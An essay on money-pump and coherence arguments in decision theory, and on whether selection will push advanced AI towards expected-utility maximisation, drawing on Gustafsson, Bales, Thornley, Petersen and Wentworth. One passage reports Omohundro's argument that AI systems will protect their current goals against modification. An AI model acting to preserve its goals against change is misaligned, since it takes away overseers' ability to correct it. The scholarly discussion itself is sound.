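A related complaint is that pump arguments assume an agent without memory. Backward induction relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, not on how it got there or what it turned down on the way. Gustafsson calls this principle decision-tree separability.

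The economist Mark Machina objected to this with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to choosing one herself. The coin favours Abigail. If the mother considered only what lay ahead, she would want to toss again. Because she remembers the toss, she gives Abigail the treat. The cautious woman with the two-stage ticket could reason similarly. When she reaches the coin flip, she has already run a one-in-three risk of getting nothing, and she may see the flip as the second half of a gamble she chose as a whole. If so, she will turn down the million, and she has no reason to pay $100 beforehand.

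Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, and a treat that Abigail wins fairly is a different outcome from one she gets by favouritism. Machina's example therefore doesn't show that it is generally rational to care about branches of the tree that are out of reach. In his view, a lost chance to keep something for free is a sunk cost, and it is irrational to mind it for its own sake. He adds that there must be some limit on what can count as part of an outcome. If "A, when I could have had it for less" can always count as a different outcome from plain A, then every sequence of choices is consistent with the axioms.

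The last point is a good one, but it concerns what can count as irrational under the axioms. A woman who remembers her gamble and keeps to it still has her $100. Gustafsson discusses a similar point by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Ahmed's agent has cyclic preferences, but where it can, it avoids any option that might lead to an outcome it would never choose from the full set of options. It would not pay the trader to go away, because A with 99 units is worse than A with 100. Ahmed notes that such an agent escapes exploitation even if it is irrational. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant to his question, but it is relevant to whether exploitable agents last.

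Gustafsson has a pump that exploits Ahmed's agent, and it works much like the one for Allais's lotteries. The agent holds a lottery that gives it A, B or C with equal probability. After the draw, the trader will offer to swap what it drew for the option it prefers to that one, for two fees. The agent would accept the swap whatever it drew, which would leave it with equal chances of A, B and C again, minus two fees, so it pays one fee in advance to avoid the offer. An agent that firmly planned to refuse every swap would lose nothing here either.

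Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, objects to the arguments on different grounds. She thinks an agent's choices should be judged by its more basic desires, which its preferences between complete outcomes only summarise. An agent could then avoid a money pump by not acting on its preferences at a critical moment, or by adjusting them for a while, and keep its cyclic preferences the rest of the time. On this view, an agent has a reason to give up the cycle only if it wants its dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations, as a shopkeeper who wants to be predictable would.

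How much a plan protects an agent depends on the agent's self-control. Rabinowicz observes that self-control varies between people, is usually stronger over short periods than long ones, and improves with practice. A person may resist three offers made in one afternoon but give in to the same three spread over ten years.

### Are expected-utility maximisers the only ones who avoid dominated strategies?

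Even if every pump works, it does not follow that only expected-utility maximisers avoid dominated strategies. The forum post *Let’s look for coherence theorems* states that claim precisely and gives a counterexample. A single player faces a hidden state, such as the result of dice not yet rolled. Each turn, the player receives some information and acts, and the game may never end. The hidden state and the actions together determine an outcome. A strategy is dominated if another does at least as well in every hidden state and better in at least one. A strategy counts as utility maximisation if it has the highest expected utility under some probabilities for the hidden states and some utilities that respect the player's ranking of outcomes. The conjecture is that every strategy that is not utility maximisation is dominated.

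In the counterexample, the hidden state is a whole number. The player can pass, or play and name a number by counting up to it one turn at a time. The player loses by naming the hidden number and wins by naming any other. Winning is better than passing, which is better than losing.

Passing is not dominated, because whatever number the player might name, there is one hidden state in which naming it loses. But no expected-utility maximiser would pass. Let winning be worth g more than passing, and losing l less. Naming the number n has an expected gain over passing of

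(1 − pₙ)g − pₙl = g − pₙ(g + l)

where pₙ is the probability that n is the hidden number. This is positive whenever pₙ is below g/(g + l). Since the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, only finitely many numbers can be at or above that limit, and some number is always safe enough. If losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, at most 1,000,001 numbers are too risky, and the player can name one of the others.

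So the conjecture is false in general. The post's author thinks it holds for single-turn games because of the complete class theorem, a known result in statistics. This presumably requires a limited menu, because a player who could name any number in one turn would face the same counterexample. The author does not know whether the conjecture holds for games that must end within some fixed number of turns.

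One commenter objects that the standard is too lenient, because a player who turns down every bet that could lose is never dominated but misses out on a lot of money. Another expects that in richer environments the strategies that escape domination will come close to utility maximisation. The author replies that adding any number of complicated rules around the number game would not change the result. The second commenter's guess could still be right for environments that resemble the real world, though nobody in the discussion proves it.

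The player who passes is clearly not exploited, since nobody takes anything from him. Gustafsson relies on the same distinction between losing something and missing out on a gain when he discusses endless series of offers. Suppose a trader keeps offering an agent more money. The agent may stop at any point and keep the money, but if it never stops, it must return everything and pay a penalty. Wherever it stops, it could have had more by stopping later, even if its preferences are impeccable. So Gustafsson does not treat missing out on a gain as a sign of irrationality.

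The table lists the results for agents that know the offers in advance. Except in the last row, the agent does not bind itself to a plan.

| Violation | Does a pump exist? | What it assumes about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle, trader leaves at the first refusal | No | It reasons backwards from the last offer |
| Cycle, persistent trader | Yes | It reasons backwards, and trusts itself to choose well even after a mistake |
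| Cycle, trader asks for payment first | Yes | It reasons backwards, and chooses well as long as it has made no mistake |
| Independence, outright reversal | Yes | The same |
| Independence, Allais's lotteries | Yes | The same, and it prefers equal chances with a smaller fee |
| Continuity | Only nearly: a fixed payment for an arbitrarily small change in risk, with no sure loss | Its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence |
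| Ambiguity aversion | Yes | Its preferences are complete and transitive, it ignores circumstances it has ruled out, and small fees do not cancel its preferences |
| Cycle, independence or ambiguity aversion, in an agent that keeps to a plan of refusing | No | It can settle on a plan, and keeping to it costs less than the trader's fee |

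## Why might exploitable agents be selected against?

The prediction that exploitable agents will not last comes mostly from people trying to work out how advanced AI systems will behave. Steve Omohundro, whose company was working on self-improving software, made an early version of it in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). He grants that it is hard to argue that such a program must obey a particular set of axioms, and thinks it more convincing to show that the program loses something by breaking them. An agent needs space, time, matter and energy for whatever it wants to do, and he calls anything that uses these up without benefit, by the agent's own standards, a vulnerability.

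His standard example is a man who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, so he keeps driving from one to the next. The man loses time and fuel even though no trader is collecting a fee from him.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, develops the idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an article on the reference site Arbital. Suppose a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. He pays $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that saves one child, and turns down dialysis machines that each cost $100,000 and save three lives. If ten of those machines were available, the same money would have saved 30 lives. He avoids this kind of waste only if his decisions fit a single price per life, so that he accepts every option that costs less per life and refuses every option that costs more,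 except when an option is too big for the remaining budget. He doesn't need to have a price in mind, or even approve of the idea of one.

An agent can also lose resources through trades that nobody planned. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades all 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. The people she traded with may never have met each other. If inconsistency wastes resources in this way, the argument doesn't depend on clever exploiters being common.

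Selection against exploitable agents depends on some process that removes wasteful behaviour. Omohundro (2009) says in *AGI-08 Talk* that competitors in a market have a reason to look for an agent's inconsistencies and take its money, which pushes the agent towards consistency. Rival species likewise exploit each other's irrational behaviour, and natural selection then tends to remove it. But both processes act only on weaknesses that competitors are exploiting at the time.

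Omohundro once watched a bird mistake its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. If the species had evolved among such bumpers, males that ignored them would have left more offspring. It hadn't, so the weakness remained. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to inspect its own design for every possible vulnerability before anything exposes it, and to remove what it finds "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". At the limit of this process, the AI would be an expected-utility maximiser.

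The condition about expense makes the prediction a claim about costs and benefits. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) accordingly expects only that such systems will try to approximate rational economic behaviour.

### The argument step by step

The philosopher Adam Bales has examined the argument most carefully, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). He applies it to artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that at least roughly matches people at creative, scientific, economic, political and military tasks. His reconstruction, with the supporting steps written out, is as follows.

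1. For any agent that violates one of the four axioms, there is a series of trades that it would accept and that would leave it with a sure loss.
2. A great deal of work and selection will go into making advanced AI capable.
3. Being exploitable makes a system less capable.
4. So advanced AI will not be exploitable.
5. So advanced AI will satisfy the four axioms, and by the representation theorem it will behave as if it maximised expected utility.
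6. Knowing this helps people to predict what advanced AI will do.

Bales expects three pressures to make AI systems more capable. People will work on improving them. Selection will favour the most capable systems, because developers keep, deploy and improve those, and money flows to them. AI will also help to improve AI, for example by generating training data or finding better training algorithms. Bales is unsure whether to expect a system to rewrite itself, as Omohundro suggests, so he does not rely on that idea.

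The claim that every violation can be pumped is false, or at least unsupported, since Gustafsson has only a near-pump for continuity. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) also rejects the claim for incomplete preferences. Bales doubts that advanced AI will avoid near-pumps as well. An AI designed to promote wellbeing might regard the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and would then pay a fixed sum to avoid any chance of it. This need not make the AI easy to exploit. If a stranger promises it an infinite benefit for £100, it may well refuse, because it has to consider whether he is lying and whether some other use of the £100 has a better chance of an infinite benefit.

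Bales mainly criticizes the claim that advanced AI will avoid exploitation. He accepts that more work on a system will plausibly make it less exploitable. But he thinks full immunity has smaller benefits and larger drawbacks than it seems to, so development and selection will probably reduce exploitability without eliminating it.

### What is immunity worth?

An agent loses nothing to an exploiter who never turns up. According to Bales, an actual exploiter must know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the means to do so. For example, if the agent's preferences go in a circle over some rare mineral, the exploiter needs a supply of that mineral.

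The examples of the driver and the hospital administrator show that an agent can lose without any exploiter. Bales replies that such cases justify only immunity to sequences of choices that are likely to arise without one. This seems right. A delivery company whose drivers go in circles has a reason to fix its route planning, but no reason to worry about circles among cities it never visits, which only an adversary might seek out.

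How much a trader can take from an agent depends on which axiom the agent violates. *Money pumping* (Armstrong, 2009) distinguishes strong money pumps from weak ones. A strong pump returns both parties to the situation they started in, so the trader can repeat it until the agent is broke or changes its preferences. A weak pump leaves the agent where it would have been without trading, minus the fees, but a lottery has been drawn along the way, so the trader can't simply repeat it. Armstrong proves that an agent with complete and continuous preferences is immune to strong pumps exactly when its preferences are transitive. If they are transitive, the agent is immune to weak pumps exactly when they also satisfy independence.

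Yudkowsky describes a weak money pump against an agent that violates independence. The agent prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A trader will toss a coin. On heads the agent gets nothing, and on tails it gets whatever a switch is set to, either the certain million or the 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at the certain million. Before the toss, the agent pays a penny to move it to the 90% chance. If the coin lands tails, the agent pays another penny to move it back. To take two more pennies, the trader needs another coin toss with millions at stake, whereas he could keep taking money from an agent with cyclic preferences using the same three objects. Other things being equal, we would therefore expect cycles to disappear faster than violations of independence, which may last a very long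 time in an agent that rarely meets the right lotteries.

An agent that notices its losses may turn the trader away. One commenter under Armstrong's post thinks this is not enough, because a group of smart agents could take turns over several years. Whether it is enough depends on what the exploited agent learns. In the three-option pump, a full round costs 3 units. If the agent walks away from each trader after two rounds, ten traders in succession take 60 of its 100 units. But if it learns from the first trader never to buy back anything it has paid to give up, its total loss is 6. This rule protects the agent without changing its preferences, though it would also stop someone who sold a coat in spring from buying it back in autumn.

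Another commenter swaps one thing for another only if the new one is worth at least 10% more, to allow for the risk that a trade goes wrong. This rule blocks a money pump if no preference in the cycle is that strong. But as a reply points out, it also means passing up some guaranteed gains.

Someone replying to the commenter who worries about groups of traders takes the pumps as evidence for convergence, because an agent that knows about them and wants to avoid them has to act more like an expected-utility maximiser. Another reply in the same discussion makes the stronger claim that real decision procedures must tend towards expected utility when others keep trying to pump them, since people violate the axioms but suffer only moderate exploitation. This does not follow, because people would also suffer only moderate exploitation if few traders tried to exploit them, or if they had learned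 to refuse suspicious offers while keeping their inconsistent preferences.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. People fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks, but they don't generally lose money repeatedly to blatant exploitation. An AI that was equally good at keeping its losses small would face only weak pressure to become fully consistent. An expected-utility maximiser would find even small avoidable losses intolerable, but an agent that isn't one yet has no particular reason to see them that way.

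Bales's other point about benefits is that exploiters have methods besides money pumps. Employers exploit workers through economic power, fraudsters rely on false information, investors profit from knowing the market better than their customers, and states threaten each other with force. None of this requires a victim with inconsistent preferences. An exploiter who can't pump an AI may deceive it instead.

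Immunity to money pumps is worth less when the exploiter has other methods, and how much less depends on the cost of his next-best one. Suppose he can take 10 units from an agent by pumping it, which costs him 1, or by fraud, which costs him 6. If the agent becomes immune to pumps, he turns to fraud and still makes a profit of 4, while the agent still loses 10. If fraud would cost him 12, he leaves the agent alone, and immunity has saved it 10. An agent that is already hard to deceive or threaten therefore gains the most from making its preferences consistent.

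AI systems may also be easier targets than people. Bales mentions that an adversary might get hold of a system's source code, which could make some kinds of exploitation more likely. Developers tend to run many copies of the same system, so an exploiter who finds a cycle in the preferences of a widely used purchasing program can try the same trades on every company that uses it, whereas working out one person's preferences lets him exploit only that person. This makes the search for weaknesses more profitable, but it also makes the developers more likely to hear about the losses and fix the program.

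### What does it cost to become consistent?

Developers who spend time making a system's preferences consistent have less time for other work. Bales suggests that teaching an AI about finance might do more to protect its money. He admits that developers could do both with enough effort, so the tradeoff matters most when effort is scarce. Exact consistency also takes computation, possibly more than any real system has.

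Consistency may even be harder for more capable systems to achieve. Bales suggests that they distinguish more features of the world and have finer preferences, which gives them more ways to be inconsistent. A system that compares 10 options has 120 groups of three in which its preferences could form a cycle, and one that compares 100 options has 161,700.

An AI system that shapes its own successor can face another kind of loss. Suppose the original system again prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences can't share all three. Suppose it ranks A first, B second and C third, and holds C and 100 units of money. When someone offers to exchange its C for A for a fee of 1, it accepts and ends up with A and 99 units. But the original prefers C to A, so by the original's standards the successor has paid to make things worse. Bales assumes here that the original cares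 about outcomes, whoever makes the choice.

A successor with transitive preferences can avoid reversing any of the original agent's preferences only by being indifferent between A, B and C. If it ranks A at least as high as B, B at least as high as C, and C at least as high as A, transitivity implies that it ranks all three equally. Nobody can pump this successor, because it never pays to swap one option for another. But it also never buys any of the improvements that the original would have paid for.

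So the original agent has to weigh the money its successor would lose to the pump against the harm of having a successor that doesn't share its preferences. Suppose the original would give up 2 units to have C rather than A. Each time its successor pays 1 unit to go from C to A, the original counts this as a loss of 3 units, as much as a full round of the pump costs. If it expects more such purchases than full rounds, it does better to pass on its cyclic preferences, perhaps with a rule against buying things back. It does better to give its successor a ranking if it expects many traders to try to pump it.

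This objection is particularly awkward for Omohundro, because he also argues that AI systems will protect their goals. He thinks a subtle change to a system's goals would make it behave badly, by its current goals, for its entire future, so it will think carefully before modifying itself. But removing a cycle from its preferences changes its goals. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh make a similar point about any agent that starts without a utility function. Expected-utility maximisers tend to sacrifice whatever their utility function leaves out for even the smallest gain in what it includes. An agent with a limited understanding of itself might leave out something it values and lose it for good, so it could reasonably decide that becoming consistent was too dangerous.

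### A board that votes in circles

Bales also points to exploitable institutions that have survived strong competition. Many companies in competitive markets have boards that decide by majority vote, and a majority of members can produce cyclic preferences just as a majority of criteria can. His example is a board of three people choosing between X, Y and Z. The rankings below produce the majorities he describes.

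| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

The board therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Suppose X, Y and Z are suppliers, and the company buys from X. A consultant who knows the rankings could recommend a switch to Z, then to Y, then back to X, and charge £10,000 each time. The board would approve every switch by two votes to one, and the company would have paid £30,000 to return to its original supplier.

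Omohundro notes that a group's irrationality often comes from conflict between members who are each rational. He expects processes to arise that remove this irrationality, but boards still make decisions by voting, which can produce inconsistent choices. Bales concludes that the exploitability either causes no serious trouble or brings benefits that outweigh the harm.

There are good reasons to think that these cycles cause little trouble. If each member were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, independently of the others, only 12 of the 216 combinations would produce a cycle, or one in eighteen. Directors also look ahead. Carol prefers Y to Z, but if she realised that a switch to Y would lead back to X, which she likes least, she would vote to stay with Z. A board can also refuse to reopen a decision for a year. Giving every decision to one director would remove the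 cycles too, but the board would then ignore what the other two know.

However, the survival of companies with voting boards is weaker evidence about selection than it seems. These companies mostly compete with each other, so they have rarely faced a consistent rival. Their survival also doesn't show how much money they lose through voting cycles, since they and their competitors might all lose a little every year.

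Bales makes the same argument about democracies, which face military and economic rivals. One government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X, and the country loses something with each change of policy. Dictators change their minds too, so again the rivals have a similar weakness. He admits that such cases are only suggestive, but they at least show that an exploitable procedure can survive strong competition for a long time.

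### How strong is the pressure?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, takes a moderate position in her reply to the AI researcher Rohin Shah. Shah had denied that these arguments show that advanced AI will be goal-directed, meaning that it will consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The difficulty for the arguments is that one can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility. Bales gives the example of an agent that pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to trade the carrot for an apple. The agent may value a banana at one moment, a carrot at the next and an apple after that, even though it looks like the victim of a money pump. Similarly, Grace describes a traveller who flies in a circle and pays for every leg, and who has probably enjoyed the trip rather than been exploited by the airline.

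Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence arguments may still discourage behaviour that they permit. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) says that advanced AI need not satisfy the axioms, but that if it is at least slightly goal-directed to begin with, there is some pressure on it to become more coherent. An agent that cares about outcomes at all loses some of what it wants through its inconsistencies, so it has some reason to remove them.

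An exploited agent has a reason of its own to change only if it sees a loss, but losing money puts it behind its competitors either way. Suppose two agents each make thirty trades at a fee of 1 and go from 100 units to 70. One has cyclic preferences, and the other is a consistent expected-utility maximiser that enjoys trading and considers the fees well spent. Only the agent with cyclic preferences has a reason to change, but a rival that keeps its money outgrows both. Competition can therefore remove consistent agents with expensive tastes as readily as inconsistent ones, so it does not select for expected-utility maximisation as such. Economists who have studied which traders survive in competitive markets have found that survival depends heavily on what a trader maximises.

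The selection pressure against an exploitable agent can be greater than zero and still too weak to justify a repair. If an agent loses 0.1 units per period to money pumps and fixing the problem takes 5 units, it needs 50 periods to recover what it spent. If its developers replace it after 20 periods, the repair is worth making only if its successors inherit it.

Yudkowsky weakens the conclusion differently. He accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But if a powerful AI's choices go in circles only in ways too complicated for people to see, it will look coherent to them, and they may as well treat it as an expected-utility maximiser. A commenter on the forum post *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, which links to Bales's paper, compares this to a weak chess player facing a stronger one. The weak player may have no better way to predict the stronger player's next move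 than to assume it will be good, even though the stronger player makes plenty of mistakes.

This is sensible advice for the weak player on how to predict an agent, but it doesn't settle whether the agent's exploitability will last. A grandmaster would see the mistakes and win. Likewise, an AI that no person can money-pump might still lose steadily to another AI, and the people watching might not understand why.

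Bales concludes that work and selection will push advanced AI closer to being unexploitable. He expects the pressure to be strong in situations that the AI is likely to meet, and strongest where exploitation is also a serious risk. Because many of an AI's deals will be with people, it might behave like an expected-utility maximiser in most of its dealings with them and be much less consistent elsewhere. He also notes that, with current methods, developers apply most of the pressure during training, so AI should be consistent mainly in situations that resemble the training environment. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly think that the case for becoming consistent is strongest in a competitive environment, where others are likely to exploit any weakness they find. They add that agents might agree to give up some individual rationality for the sake of the group.

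This is close to what Omohundro says about markets and evolution, which remove the weaknesses that competitors actually exploit. He and Bales differ mainly over a system that examines itself. Omohundro expects such a system to also remove weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, where the repair doesn't take too many resources. But the system has lost nothing to these weaknesses so far, so it has to guess how likely an exploiter is and how much the exploiter would take. If it guesses low, as it reasonably might for an obscure cycle among things it rarely trades, the repair will not seem worthwhile.

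## Can an agent keep incomplete preferences without being exploited?

Repairing an inconsistency is worth the effort only if the inconsistency harms the agent, and gaps in an agent's preferences may do no harm. Suppose an agent owns a violin (A) and 100 coins, and a trader owns a canoe (B). The agent has no preference between the violin and the canoe, even if one coin is added to or removed from either side. It therefore has no preference between B and A-minus, the violin with one coin fewer, though it prefers A to A-minus.

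The trader offers the canoe for the violin, then offers the violin back for the canoe and one coin. The agent has nothing against either swap, so it accepts both. It ends up with A-minus, the violin and one coin fewer, although it could have kept A by refusing both offers. *There are no coherence theorems* credits this pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who suggested it in 1997.

An agent with cyclic preferences accepts each trade because it prefers what the trader offers. Here the agent's preferences allow both swaps but don't require either, so it could keep the violin, or take the canoe and stop there, without acting against any preference. Thornley calls such a pump non-forcing.

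A non-forcing pump can still ruin an agent that makes such choices at random. Suppose the trader keeps offering the canoe for the violin whenever the agent has the violin, and the violin for the canoe and a coin whenever it has the canoe. If the agent accepts each offer with a probability of one half, a full round takes four offers on average and costs one coin, so the agent loses all its money after about 400 offers. It never prefers to refuse, because each offer changes its wealth by at most one coin, which is too little to give it a preference.

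### Remembering what it turned down

Thornley's remedy is for the agent never to choose an option if it has already turned down one it prefers. When the agent takes the canoe, it turns down A, so it later refuses A-minus and keeps the canoe. It has no preference between the canoe and A-minus, so refusing doesn't require the self-control that an agent with cyclic preferences can need for resolute choice.

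Thornley proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between X and Y. The policy could make the agent act against its preferences only by ruling out X, because X is worse than A, and leaving Y, which is worse than X. But then, by transitivity, Y is also worse than A. Both options were therefore worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

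In the violin example, memory is enough. The agent can refuse A-minus even if the second offer takes it by surprise.

In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley uses a puzzle that begins with a choice between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari to argue that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time. He also argues that the link between what an agent prefers and what it may choose is subtler than people usually assume. The violin example suggests why. A-minus is no worse than the canoe, so an agent choosing between them for the first time may take either, but an agent that has just given up A should not take the inferior A-minus.

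Thornley concludes that there are no coherence theorems, by which he means theorems stating that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. He reviews the results that other writers have cited for this claim, and none applies to an agent with incomplete preferences.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it doesn't rule out gaps |
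|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | Preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy the four axioms | It has nothing to do with losses |
| Savage's theorem | The same kind of result, with the probabilities derived from the agent's preferences | It has nothing to do with losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break the rules of probability expose an agent to a sure loss | They concern beliefs, not preferences |
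| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It concerns beliefs, not preferences |
| The complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, which claimed to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities but overlooked completeness.

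A commenter finds Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem odd and offers a theorem as a counterexample. Suppose an agent can put a price on any swap, and no trader can profit by leading it through a series of swaps back to where it started. If the agent would pay to swap A for B and B for C, it must demand payment to swap C for A. Thornley accepts the theorem but replies that it only excludes cycles. The theorem also assumes completeness, because an agent that can price every swap has no gaps in its preferences.

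Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences. If the case for completeness fails, those arguments don't apply directly to an agent with gaps in its preferences. An agent with cyclic preferences can still be exploited, though, because the three-option pump works even if the agent has gaps elsewhere.

### Petersen's rule

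An agent can also lose out by being too cautious. Suppose the trader offers the canoe for the agent's violin, and will then trade back the violin plus one coin for the canoe. If the agent keeps the violin because it has no reason to want the canoe, it misses a free coin.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule that deals with both problems. It builds on a rule called Strong Maximality from Richard Bradley (2015). To apply Strong Maximality, the agent first discards every option that is worse than some other option. It then discards any option that it considers exactly as good as a discarded one, and repeats this until nothing more drops out. In symbols, with ≻ for strict preference and ~ for indifference, and S for the set of options:

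M₀(S) = {x in S : no y in S has y ≻ x}

Mₖ₊₁(S) = {x in Mₖ(S) : no y in S outside Mₖ(S) has y ~ x}

M(S) is the set of options that remain at the end. Bradley proves that at least one option always remains if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that no cycle of options, each at least as good as the next, contains a strict preference.

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this to plans. Let Ω(0) be the set of plans available at the start, and Ω(n) the set still available at step n. The agent may follow plan p at step n if and only if:

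(a) p is in M(Ω(n)), and

(b) no q in M(Ω(0)) has q ≻ p.

Condition (a) covers what the agent can still do, and condition (b) compares that with the best it could have done from the start. If several plans meet both conditions, the agent may follow any of them. The table applies the rule to both examples and names each plan after the option it leads to.

| Situation | Available | Meet (a) | Meet (a) and (b) |
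|---|---|---|---|
| A-minus example, start | A, B, A-minus | A, B | A, B |
| A-minus example, after taking the canoe | B, A-minus | B, A-minus | B |
| A-plus example, start | A, B, A-plus | B, A-plus | B, A-plus |
| A-plus example, after taking the canoe | B, A-plus | B, A-plus | B, A-plus |

In the A-minus example, the agent may keep the violin or take the canoe, but it won't buy the violin back. In the A-plus example, it has to give up the violin, because it could follow a plan that is better than keeping it. It may then keep the canoe or take A-plus.

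Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain, even when some events happen by chance. One version of the proof covers agents that make a new plan at every step, and it requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Another version, for agents that reason backwards from the end, doesn't need this condition. Strong Maximality alone isn't enough for agents that reason backwards, because they compare only what lies ahead of each choice. Both versions assume that the agent's preferences stay the same.

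The rule requires the agent to remember either the plan it chose or the best plans it had at the start. This need not take much memory. Suppose an agent deals in ten kinds of goods and can rank options within each kind but never between kinds. It only has to remember the best option it has turned down of each kind, so ten entries are enough even after a thousand offers. But all parts of the agent must have access to these entries. If a company runs two copies of a purchasing program with separate memories, one copy may swap the violin for the canoe and the other may buy the violin back for an extra coin, and neither copy's memory will show that the rule was broken.

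Following the rule might also gradually close the gaps in the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent doesn't foresee the second offer when it takes the canoe. The trader then offers A-minus, and because the agent once turned down A, it keeps the canoe. It now reliably chooses B over A-minus, as if it preferred B. Petersen calls this trammelling and finds that it has limits. If no new options appear, the agent's choice between the options it could pick at the start stays arbitrary. If new options do appear, and the options fall into separate kinds as in the example above, the agent still chooses arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are kinds. Intuitively, the agent narrows each kind down to the best it can get but never has to rank those against each other. Petersen admits that the case where the agent foresees all its choices rests partly on a conceptual argument, and that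 the proofs don't cover agents that face both unforeseen options and chance.

### Would the agent choose to fill its gaps?

An agent that can avoid exploitation might still have a reason to complete its preferences. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2019 that nothing need be wrong with incomplete preferences. He later changed his mind, and *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better by committing in advance to trades that fill the gaps in those preferences.

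An agent with incomplete preferences can be treated as a committee. For example, suppose John and David share a pizza and change the topping only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities for the three toppings they disagree about are as follows.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. If they have mushroom, John vetoes a switch to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a switch to pepperoni. Mushroom matches the violin, pepperoni the violin with an extra coin, and anchovy the canoe.

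Suppose John and David share 80 pizzas, half starting with mushroom and half with anchovy. For each pizza, there is a one-half chance that they are offered a switch to anchovy, a one-quarter chance that they are offered a switch to pepperoni, and a one-quarter chance that they get no offer. Without an agreement, John vetoes anchovy on 20 mushroom pizzas, and David vetoes pepperoni on 10 anchovy pizzas. They change only the 10 mushroom pizzas for which they are offered pepperoni.

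Now suppose they sign a contract before the offers begin. David gives up his veto. They toss a coin, and John gives up his veto if it lands heads. On average, this turns 10 mushroom pizzas into anchovy and 10 anchovy pizzas into pepperoni, which leaves 10 fewer mushroom pizzas, 10 more pepperoni pizzas and the same number of anchovy pizzas.

| | No contract | David yields, John tosses a coin | Both yield |
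|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom pizzas | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Anchovy pizzas | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Pepperoni pizzas | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| John's average utility | 1.625 | 1.75 | 1.625 |
| David's average utility | 2.125 | 2.25 | 2.5 |

The coin matters because David would get the whole benefit if both gave up their vetoes without it. With the coin, each gains 0.125 per pizza. After heads, the pair ranks pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third. After tails, it ranks pepperoni first and never trades between the other two, which Wentworth and Lorell treat as indifference. In both cases, a utility function fits the pair's choices.

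Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar contract is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between either and a third. They therefore expect the agent to keep filling such gaps until it maximises a utility function. If the members of a group don't think of the contract themselves, a middleman could arrange it for a share of the gains. The argument assumes that the members agree on which offers are likely, since otherwise there may be no contract that looks good to all of them. It also assumes, strangely, that they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or the training of an AI system could supply the foresight.

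Thornley replies that the gain comes from removing the short-sighted veto, and an agent that knows its options doesn't use one. He proposes the Caprice Rule, under which the agent avoids any sequence of trades if another available sequence does at least as well by all its utility functions and better by at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the rest. If the pair knows that it can go from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni, it won't stay with mushroom. If it compares whole policies for the 80 pizzas, it won't choose to trade without a contract, because both members do better with the coin. But it still has no preference between the two contracts in the table, since John does better under one and David under the other.

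An agent that doesn't know its options, however, may keep the violin without realising that the canoe would have led to A-plus. It then doesn't notice a loss and has no reason to change its preferences. Thornley compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

This is a good answer to the claim that the agent will reform itself, but rivals that happen to collect the extra coin still get richer, and a training process that rewards coins will favour them. Thornley accepts that a designer with foresight might give a short-sighted agent complete preferences, but replies that this is not the traditional claim and that the designer might have good reasons to want gaps in the agent's preferences.

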